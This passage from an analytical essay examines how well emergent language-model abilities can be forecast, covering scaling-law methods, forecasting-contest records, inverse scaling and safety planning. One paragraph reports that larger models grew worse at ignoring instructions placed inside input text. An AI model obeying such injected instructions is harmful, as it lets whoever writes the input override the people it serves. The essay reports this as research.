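Fine-tuning offers a different kind of early sign. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that models trained on examples of a task begin to do better than chance at a higher loss, and so at a smaller scale, than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. The more examples they train on, the earlier this happens. If $E(D)$ is the loss at which scores begin to rise after training on $D$ examples, then

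$$E(D) = E_0 + k\,(\ln D)^{q}$$

where $E_0$, $k$ and $q$ come from fitting. The forecaster measures how the threshold moves as $D$ shrinks, then extends the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

Snell and colleagues fitted this formula to partly trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, which did little or no better than chance on four tests when prompted. They checked the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and all four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 nats of the true ones. The forecasts worked for thresholds that took up to 4.3 times as much computation to reach on a broad exam and 3.9 times as much on school mathematics problems, but only 2.3 times as much on a grammar test and 1.9 times as much on a common-sense test.

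A tolerance of 0.1 nats is fairly generous. In a separate forecast about hard programming problems, Snell and colleagues converted a gap of 0.15 nats into the difference between 70 and 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats is nearly a threefold error in model size, which is not much smaller than how far ahead their best forecasts reached. They predicted that Llama 2 models would start solving these problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters. They acknowledge that their method falls far short of OpenAI's thousandfold lead, but OpenAI was predicting the growth of an ability that its smaller models already had.

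### Hints in place of scale

van Adrichem and colleagues come closest to combining the two, with a thousandfold lead from models that score near zero. They make a test easier by degrees, for example by showing the model a worked solution with some of the words hidden. With half the words visible, every model trained with at least $9\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations scored above 7 percent on school mathematics problems. Without hints, models stayed near zero until about $10^{22}$ operations, roughly a thousand times as many.

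More help therefore acts much like more scale. If $H$ is the amount of help, the score above a minimum level roughly follows

$$\text{score} = \ell + \frac{u-\ell}{1+e^{-(\beta_1\log_{10} C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)}}$$

where $\ell$ and $u$ are the curve's lower and upper limits and the $\beta$s are fitted constants. The forecaster fits this to small models at every level of help, then sets $H$ to zero and $C$ to the computation of the large model.

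In their best experiment, van Adrichem and colleagues gave small models hints from a stronger model, which had seen the solution and influenced each token the small models wrote. Using only models trained with up to $10^{20}$ operations, they predicted the score of one trained with $10^{23}$ to within 3 percentage points of its actual 25.9 percent. A standard curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to $10^{22}$ operations improved it by only one point. Across five families of models and three tests, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

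This is probably the strongest evidence so far that an ability can be predictable even while scores stay near zero, but I expect such predictions to be less reliable in practice than the median suggests.

The simpler hints, which don't need a stronger model, gave forecasts for this series that were far off in opposite directions, and only their average was good. The main results also leave out families in which every model scored zero without hints, so they don't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

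### Luck between runs

The hinted forecasts also depended on training several copies of each small model with different random seeds. Their average error was 3.3 points with several seeds at most sizes, compared with 10.2 points with only the original seed at each size.

Seeds can do more than add noise. In Lin and Wang's parity experiment, the seed alone decided whether a network learned to generalise. If runs fall into two groups in this way, the average can jump even though neither group improves. Suppose every run ends with a score of either 5 or 85 percent, and larger models are more likely to end up in the successful group:

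| Parameters | Runs that succeed | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| 200 million | 25% | 25% | 5% |
| 400 million | 75% | 65% | 85% |
| 800 million | 95% | 81% | 85% |

Between 200 and 400 million parameters, the average rises by 40 points and the median by 80. A developer who trains one model of each size would see the first success at 400 million parameters about half the time, at a smaller size 29 percent of the time, and at 800 million or more 18 percent of the time. The apparent threshold would therefore depend partly on luck. Training many models at 200 million parameters would give the developer a useful warning, because a quarter of them would already succeed.

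### Using other developers' models

Most researchers can't afford to train even a series of small models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used 77 published models from 21 families. Families differ in how efficiently they turn computation into ability, so computation alone predicts ability poorly across families. The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming were closely correlated. Three measures, each combining the test scores, accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in those scores, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80 percent. Within a family, the first measure rose linearly with the logarithm of computation.

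Ruan and colleagues used these measures to predict scores on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted curves to the scores of 47 weaker models and tested the curves on 30 stronger ones. The scores followed smooth S-shaped curves, and the forecasts were often accurate even when the weaker models did only slightly better than chance. The abilities had seemed to appear suddenly partly because the earlier data covered only a few models spread over a huge range of sizes.

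They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up well. The method did less well on a phonetic transcription task, possibly because the standard tests don't cover the skills the task requires.

These forecasts use the stronger model's own scores on standard tests as an input. They can therefore predict how an existing model will do on a new task, but a developer must forecast those scores from computation before predicting a model that nobody has trained yet. Ruan and colleagues found that forecasting from computation within one model family typically takes at least five models. Even then, each of the two families they tried gave an accurate forecast on one task and a poor one on another.

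### Reinforcement learning, reasoning and agents

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after pretraining often brings out latent abilities, so models pretrained with similar amounts of computation can perform very differently. A forecast based on pretraining loss doesn't account for these differences.

Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The average reward often changes unevenly with scale, so *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces it with a version of the Elo rating used to compare chess players. This rating rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation, and the paper extrapolated it over as much as a hundredfold increase in computation. That is encouraging, but the result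 is for reinforcement learning agents in general and doesn't establish the same for language models. The rating also doesn't show which new behaviours an agent will learn.

The evidence on reasoning is more direct. Ruan and colleagues used only models up to about the level of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to predict the gain that stronger models would get on school mathematics from writing out their reasoning. Van Adrichem and colleagues made hinted forecasts for model families that had already gone through later training, on competition mathematics and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. These forecasts beat standard curves in most cases. But the models in a released family may differ in more than size, and the researchers could not tell how much of the remaining error came from such differences.

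Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores on two collections of tasks for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Programming skill was an especially useful predictor. But the forecasts for one collection were somewhat too low when they held out more of the stronger models. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest giving an agent the first part of a successful attempt as a hint, but they haven't tested this. Measuring long tasks is also expensive. They estimate that a single attempt at one cyberattack simulation costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so letting a weak model try 100,000 times would be unaffordable.

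### Abilities without a test

All these methods predict scores on tests that already exist, and each needs something more:

| Method | Increase in computation | Result | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law for success rates (OpenAI) | 1,000 times | Accurate on most of HumanEval | Problems that small models sometimes solve |
| Repeated attempts (Hu and colleagues) | About 2.6 times | Within 0.05% to 19% of the true rate | An automatic way to check answers |
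| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Threshold within 0.1 nats | Training examples of the task |
| Hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1,000 times in the best case | Within 3 points | Worked solutions |
| Published models (Ruan and colleagues) | Up to about 75 times in the main test | Mostly accurate | The larger model's scores on standard tests |

A developer can meet these requirements for programming problems, but not for an ability that nobody has thought of. In 2018, a researcher could have used the power laws of Hestness and colleagues to forecast the loss of a much larger language model. But few-shot prompting had no established test, so the researcher would have had no scores from smaller models to extrapolate.

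Scores on standard tests are closely related, which makes prediction somewhat easier. Once someone writes a new test, researchers can often use published models' scores to learn quickly how it relates to the others. But developers chose the standard tests to measure abilities they wanted, and a harmful ability such as deceiving human raters may not track those scores as closely.

Fine-tuning and hints can also show whether a suspected ability is close to emerging. A developer worried that its next model could write malicious software could collect problems with solutions and test how much fine-tuning or hinting the current model needs to solve them. This method requires someone to suspect the ability first. Steinhardt's rule that an ability is a good candidate if it would lower training loss can suggest abilities to test, but almost any skill that appears in human writing would qualify.

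## How well have forecasters anticipated what scaling brought?

A developer can use results from small models to estimate how its next model will score on an existing test. Anyone forecasting AI progress in general also has to guess how much computation companies will buy, which methods researchers will invent and when the results will come out. Since 2021, several groups have collected such forecasts, and many of the dates they covered have passed. Forecasters usually underestimated progress on test scores and mathematics, sometimes by decades, but some of their other forecasts were too high.

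### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

Steinhardt's research group organised one of the first scored forecasting contests in August 2021. It paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score any AI system would achieve on four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the tests were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from secondary-school to postgraduate level. The other two covered classifying videos and recognising images that an attacker has altered to fool the network.

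The forecasters expected scores of 12.7 percent on MATH and 57.1 percent on MMLU by June 2022. The actual scores were 50.3 and 68 percent, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), and the forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely. Results were also somewhat better than they expected on video classification, and somewhat worse on resistance to altered images. The forecasters had surprised Steinhardt by predicting more than 50 percent on MATH by 2025, and Google's Minerva model reached that level three years early.

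The forecasters had some bad luck. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express, and Google published the MATH result on the day the forecasts came due. The previous best score was about 7 percent, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. But the software doesn't explain the whole error. Steinhardt also paid another group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast with no such limit, and they put the chance of a score above 50.3 percent by 2026 at only about one in four.

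The next year's forecasts were better. Steinhardt registered his own in July 2022. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he slightly overestimated the MATH result, which was 69.6 percent, and slightly underestimated MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Steinhardt had also published his reasons, and most of the improvements he listed happened, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. The forecasters may have learned from their mistakes, but the year was also easier to forecast, because the best MATH score rose by about 19 points, compared with 43 the year before.

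### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and related trends. Some were experts in the subject, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, later scored the 38 questions whose answers were known. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what happened in AI:

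| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes were far from independent, since better language models raised all four results, so the superforecasters' errors are closer to one large mistake than to four. Multiplying their probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but that would be the chance of all four outcomes only if they were independent.

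The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not clearly beat the rule. The institute notes that many questions were about slow-moving trends, which such a rule predicts well.

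Extending a trend works less well when the method changes. In an online discussion of GPT-3, one commenter estimated how large a model would have to be to multiply five-digit numbers. Accuracy on two-digit multiplication had risen from about 10 to 30 percent between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models. On subtraction, GPT-3 lost about 90 percent of its accuracy between two-digit and five-digit problems. The commenter assumed that accuracy would triple with each further increase of roughly 13-fold in parameters, and that multiplication would lose the same share of accuracy as subtraction on longer problems. The commenter concluded that it would take three more such increases, to about 400 trillion parameters.

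The calculation follows from its assumptions, but developers found more efficient ways to get long sums right. A model can use a calculator or write out its working, and the small models on Wei and colleagues' list managed eight-digit addition by writing out theirs. The commenter had acknowledged that a better design could change the answer.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who followed AI closely did much better when predicting one year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

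| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
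| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced a score of 24 percent while the survey was open, so many respondents only had to predict the rise from 24 to 40.

The survey's most worrying miss was about weapons. Respondents gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give a beginner meaningful help with such weapons. Epoch AI also mentions a 2025 study in which superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated how much models would help people with biology.

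The clearest overestimates came from people who expected very fast progress. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month in *AI 2027* how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent. For example, in the scenario the best SWE-bench score reached 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was 74.5 percent.

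Public figures have made bolder claims. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of five settled predictions as failures, including that AI would make radiologists obsolete and would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The annual State of AI Report has a fuller record. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. Each names an event or threshold and a deadline about a year away, so most of the failures were probably events that had not happened by the deadline.

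### Famous mathematical problems

Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous open questions, the Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by the end of 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers about when AI would solve such a problem. Other groups have considered similar questions, including Metaculus forecasters in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) and experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel (2025).

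| Who forecast | What they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | Median around 2054 |
| 17 forecasters on Metaculus | AI solves a Millennium problem alone and a journal publishes it | Median December 2035 |
| 277 experts on LEAP, August and September 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

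OpenAI solved one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On October 6 it released 722 manuscripts that each solved a well-known open problem, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof has 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs.

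The median researcher in the 2024 survey had expected to wait about 30 years for something that took 21 months.

The LEAP forecasts were also too low, but the question's wording accounts for some of the gap. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland explains in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview from the Forecasting Research Institute, that he gave only a 2 percent chance by 2027 for this reason. That forecast will probably count as a success even though AI solved a problem in 2026. He gave 40 percent, twice the panel's median, for 2030, when the rule matters less.

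Mayland relied mainly on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, though another company solved one first. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few others who predicted the progress in mathematics.

Most forecasters were still surprised by the Riemann proof, even after OpenAI's October results. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Metaculus forecasters predicted a proof in the 2040s as late as July 2026, and around 2035 just before the announcement. Many of them don't update their entries often, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than those dates. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently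 proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that a dinner companion asked him the night before the announcement whether AI was still several years from a proof. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

Forecasters may since have overcorrected. Within about a week, traders on a prediction market raised the chance from 5 percent to over 50 percent that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. Mowshowitz thinks 5 percent was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

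### How fast 2026 went

Todd's own forecast was reasonable but quickly went out of date. In August 2025 he joined the LEAP panel and predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most. He did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The best score reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On Tier 4, the hardest part of the test, the best score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported.

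Some forecasters correctly predicted AI's progress on FrontierMath. On the question *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, traders on the play-money market Manifold considered 2026 the most likely year, at 41 percent.

Progress outside mathematics was less of a surprise. In January 2026 a forecaster at the blog Planned Obsolescence made ten predictions for the year, then checked them in August (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). By then AI systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad, and the forecaster had given an 80 percent chance that AI would solve its hardest problem. But no AI agent was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, which the forecaster had given a 20 percent chance. Tasks like this are harder to train on than mathematics, because no program can check whether a wedding went well. That can't be the whole explanation, though, since forecasters overestimated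 progress on SWE-bench, where programs can check the solutions, and underestimated revenue.

In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The previous record was 169, and the new score was above the earlier trend of about 14 points a year.

That month, several forecasters also brought forward their dates for much more capable systems. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, had already brought its dates forward in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and again, slightly, in August. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times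 as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. They now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that another group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

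These new dates are forecasts, so they don't yet show that the old ones were wrong. They also depend heavily on METR's rough estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. But the speed-up surprised people who had spent years modelling it. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged AI's contribution to software research to be behind their 2027 scenario, and by November it was five months ahead.

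### Errors of timing and errors of kind

Seventeen forecasts in the contests and surveys above can be sorted by direction:

| Forecasts | Too low | About right | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind forecasts for June 2022 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Numerical questions in the survey for 2025 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
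| Total | 10 | 4 | 3 |

The total makes the pattern look more consistent than it is, because MATH and MMLU each appear three times and the institute highlighted the tournament's biggest surprises. Still, forecasts of AI abilities were too low much more often than too high. One of the three overestimates was about public concern rather than an AI ability.

In all these cases, forecasters misjudged when a named ability would arrive or how strong it would be. None of the mistakes involved an ability that nobody had named. People had discussed the most surprising achievements of 2025 and 2026 for years. In August 2020, for example, the Metaculus user isinlor asked *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or download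 and fine-tune a language model by itself.

This is weak evidence that errors of kind are rare, because a forecasting contest can only cover abilities that its question writers have already thought of. Such errors are more likely to show up in developers' own reports. GPT-2's ability to translate French surprised its developers, but translation was a familiar ability, and they were surprised only that the model had learned it from so little French text. In-context learning is a better candidate for an error of kind, because few people seem to have expected it before GPT-2.

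Whether something counts as an error of kind also depends on how broadly one describes the ability. A 2015 prediction that AI would "use language well" would in a sense have covered GPT-3's few-shot learning, but it would not have helped anyone design a test for that ability.

Developers can prepare for an ability they have identified even when they are wrong about when it will arrive. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework defined what a model would have to do to count as a high biological risk. The company could therefore check each new model against that definition, even though most forecasters didn't expect one to meet it in 2025.

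## How much do a handful of cases show about future models?

Steinhardt's argument matters most for abilities nobody has named, because developers can't design tests for them in advance. He expects larger models to surprise people because earlier increases in size did. The strength of that inference depends on how he chose his cases and how many times models grew without a surprise.

### How the cases got on the list

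Steinhardt concedes that his four episodes probably suffer from selection bias and recency effects, because dramatic and recent changes come to mind first. But he predicts that his point would still hold with a more careful list. He says he left out several ambiguous examples, and he offers to bet on more phase transitions with any reader who disagrees.

The list has no cases where a system grew and nothing new happened, so leaving out ambiguous examples doesn't solve the problem. Someone who collects only confirmed plane crashes can't work out how safe flying is. His survey of other sciences also leaves out cases where nothing new happened.

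The bet shows that he is confident, but he named no terms, and a bet that *some* transition will happen is very easy to win. Suppose researchers track 87 tasks that no model can do, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of a sudden improvement in the next generation. The chance that at least one task improves suddenly is about 99 percent, although any particular task is unlikely to.

### A trend of broken trends

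Steinhardt also argues that relying only on extrapolation is self-defeating. The four breaks in trends that he lists, from about 1995 to 2021, came 20 years, 5 years and 1 year apart. Someone who extrapolates trends should extrapolate this one too, and so expect other trends to break more and more often.

If this trend continued, with each gap a quarter of the one before, the next break would come after three months, the one after that about three weeks later, and infinitely many within four months. The trend therefore can't continue, and the evidence for it was always weak, since it consists of four dates. The loss curves behind scaling laws, by contrast, span more than seven orders of magnitude, as Wei and colleagues note. A forecaster can trust those curves and ignore the four dates without being inconsistent.

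The shrinking gaps between breaks may also come from how people look for breaks. People recall recent breaks more easily, and that alone would make a list contain more of them. Researchers also test models on far more tasks than they used to. The Decathlon had 10 tasks in 2018, and BIG-Bench had over 200 in 2022. If one task in ten breaks its trend with each new generation of models, the first collection will show one break and the second more than 20, even though the rate per task is the same.

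Still, Steinhardt is right that some trends break and that a forecaster who extends all of them will sometimes be badly wrong. In a reply to a reader, he suggested giving data and conceptual argument roughly equal weight, though he said he leans 70 to 30 towards data.

### Counting the tasks that did not jump

Wei and colleagues provide much of the missing denominator in an appendix, where they sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by how scores changed with scale. Adding up their lists gives these totals:

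| How scores changed with scale | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 | 28% |
| Jumped from near chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% |
| Jumped from near chance with PaLM, a later Google model | 42 | 20% |
| Stayed near chance | 45 | 21% |
| Beat chance, but with no relation to scale | 27 | 13% |
| Got worse | 5 | 2% |
| Other, such as too few examples | 8 | 4% |

Jumps were therefore common, slightly more so than smooth improvement. The type of task was little help in predicting them. Arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share of jumps, and Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern overall.

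These labels are partly subjective, since two of the researchers assigned them by eye and had to decide what counts as near chance. BIG-Bench also has numerical measures. *Linearity* measures how reliably scores improve with scale, and *breakthroughness* measures how far a model learns a task only after passing some critical size. If $y_i$ is the score of the $i$-th smallest model, breakthroughness, as Schaeffer and colleagues give it, is

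$$B = \pm\,\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

with a plus sign if the best score belongs to a larger model than the worst score does. The formula divides the total change by the size of a typical step. Five models that score 5, 20, 35, 50 and 65 get a value of 4, while five that score 1, 2, 1, 3 and 60 get about 37.

The measure depends heavily on which sizes developers train. Adding three models that score 17, 31 and 45 between the last two in the second series would lower the value from 37 to about 4. PaLM came in only three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), so some of its 42 jumps might look gradual with more models in between. The measure also depends on the choice of score. Schaeffer and colleagues found that at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scores ever showed a possible jump by this measure.

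Performance on a task can also jump and still be predictable. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), Ye, Fu and colleagues trained a small network on over 56,000 BIG-Bench results to predict other results. It accounted for 94 percent of the variation on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and 95 percent on the rest. One of the tasks it predicted best was a form of arithmetic with high breakthroughness, a measure of how suddenly performance improves as models grow. But the training data usually included the same task with other models or other prompts, so the network was filling in missing results rather than forecasting how a larger model would perform. In a harder test, the training data included no results for the model family on the task being predicted, and the network sometimes predicted jumps that didn't happen.

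*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 percent, improved along a predictable curve. The other 28 include tasks whose scores declined, varied erratically or showed no trend, as well as tasks that improved suddenly, so sudden improvements make up less than 61 percent of the total. A task's category can also change between studies. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one study but improved cleanly in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other details. The earlier study, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), had found that the average over many tasks is predictable, and left individual tasks to later work. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that carefully chosen scores reduce this irregularity but don't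 remove it.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Some trends reverse, so extrapolating from them can predict change in the wrong direction. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that offered prizes of up to $100,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Of the 99 entries, eleven won the lowest prize, $5,000, and none met the criteria for a higher one.

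In one winning task, the model had to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the sentence ended in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder", presumably because they had memorized the proverb better. In another, the model had to answer multiple-choice questions such as "A beagle is not a type of...?" Small models answered at random, while many larger ones processed the rest of the question correctly but missed the "not", so they did worse than chance.

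Many of these declines later reversed. By one count, scores on 7 of the 11 tasks rose again in the largest PaLM models, though McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of those seven, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. GPT-4 did well on several tasks but still failed the one with altered proverbs.

One reversal went the other way, on a task where models had to copy or capitalise sentences without obeying any instructions inside them. Models got better at this up to about $10^{21}$ operations of training computation, then got worse, apparently because they had become better at following instructions. A developer who tested only the smaller models would have concluded that scale was making them safer against attacks that place instructions in the input text.

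The contest doesn't show how common such tasks are, because it paid people to find them. BIG-Bench, where performance declined on 5 of 210 tasks, is a better guide to that. But the contest does show that even the direction of a trend in small models can be misleading.

### Do the cases belong together?

To estimate the chance of an event, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, a group of past cases that resemble the one in question. The cases usually cited as surprises differ a good deal:

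| Case | What grew | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and learning | Affordable storage | The methods researchers used |
| Computation and deep networks | Affordable computation | The methods researchers used |
| General pretrained models | Models, data and the part that tasks share | The methods researchers used |
| In-context learning | Model size and training data | What a model could do |
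| Three-digit addition | Model size | What a model could do |
| Grokking | Training steps | Accuracy on new examples of one task |
| Double descent | Model size, training steps or data | Error on new examples of one task |

Of the seven cases, only in-context learning and addition involve a larger model gaining an unfamiliar ability, which is the kind of surprise that worries people. These two aren't independent, because both come from OpenAI's GPT series and GPT-3 did addition by using examples in the prompt, which is itself in-context learning, so the sample for this question is closer to one case than to seven.

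A broader class, such as "surprises about deep learning", would include all seven cases, but it would support only the prediction that something about deep learning will surprise someone again. That prediction is almost certainly true but too broad to help a developer prepare for anything specific.

### What Laplace's rule gives

A simple way to turn a record into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event happened in $s$ of $n$ trials, the rule estimates the chance that it happens in the next trial as

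$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that, before the first trial, all values of that chance were equally likely. The answer depends on what one counts as a trial:

| Trial | Success | Record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An episode on Steinhardt's list | Growth changed machine learning in kind | 4 of 4 | 83% |
| A year from 1990 to 2021 | A break on his list | 4 of 32 | 15% |
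| A year from 2012 to 2021 | A break on his list | 3 of 10 | 33% |
| A BIG-Bench task | Scores jump with scale | 67 of 210 | 32% |
| A BIG-Bench task on which earlier models stayed near chance | A PaLM model does clearly better than chance | 42 of 87 | 48% |
| A step from one GPT model to the next, up to GPT-4 | An ability that hardly anyone had expected | 1 of 3 | 40% |

The 83 percent is worthless as an estimate because only successes could get on the list. The rule would give the same figure even if growth changed machine learning qualitatively only once in a thousand times.

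The 48 percent estimate is the most informative because it includes failures. It suggests that a much larger model has a fair chance of succeeding at a task on which every earlier model failed. But scale isn't the only cause. On 14 of the 42 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM already beat chance with fewer parameters and slightly less computation than GPT-3, perhaps because of better training data. Without those 14, the estimate is 33 percent.

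The last row is closest to Steinhardt's worry and has the least evidence behind it. Its one success is in-context learning in GPT-2, and whether to count another for GPT-3 or GPT-4 is a matter of judgement. The rule would give 20 percent even with no successes, so much of the estimate comes from the rule's starting assumption.

### What safety planning needs

A surprise that was predictable in principle can still do harm, because the people responsible for safety are just as unprepared if nobody made the right measurement beforehand. Even a known danger can be hard to measure. CSET gives the example of a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours drafting plans for biological attacks, and researchers then scored the plans. Such trials took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and run, and there is no obvious score that would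 rise smoothly as smaller models got closer to being useful for planning an attack.

The opposing view is that foreseeable surprises call for better measurement, not general alarm. OpenAI could have foreseen GPT-3's improvement in addition by counting correct digits in a smaller model's answers. A warning that anything might happen would not have led it to do that. The science committee of the US House of Representatives took this view too far when it wrote that Schaeffer and colleagues' paper had "debunked" emergent abilities. A smooth score gives no advance warning if it is found only after the ability has appeared.

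Each side is right about a different kind of ability. Measurement is more useful for abilities that people can name, and it should start early because forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on existing tests. For other abilities, developers need precautions that don't depend on knowing what will appear, such as testing a model at intervals during training, releasing it to a few users first, and being able to withdraw it.

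The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 experts helped write, takes a position between the two. It warns that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably", but adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable they are and can't yet tell whether new forecasting methods will help. Its example is a sharp improvement in adding large numbers when users prompted models to work step by step. This is weak support for the claim about growth, because the prompting changed, not the scale of the models. But it does show that an ability can appear after training, through changes that a forecast based on training computation doesn't cover.

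The same report warns of "unknown unknowns" and says testing before release can't anticipate every failure. Many of the methods it lists for identifying risks, such as threat modelling, start from dangers that someone can describe. An exception is the bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws the developer has missed.

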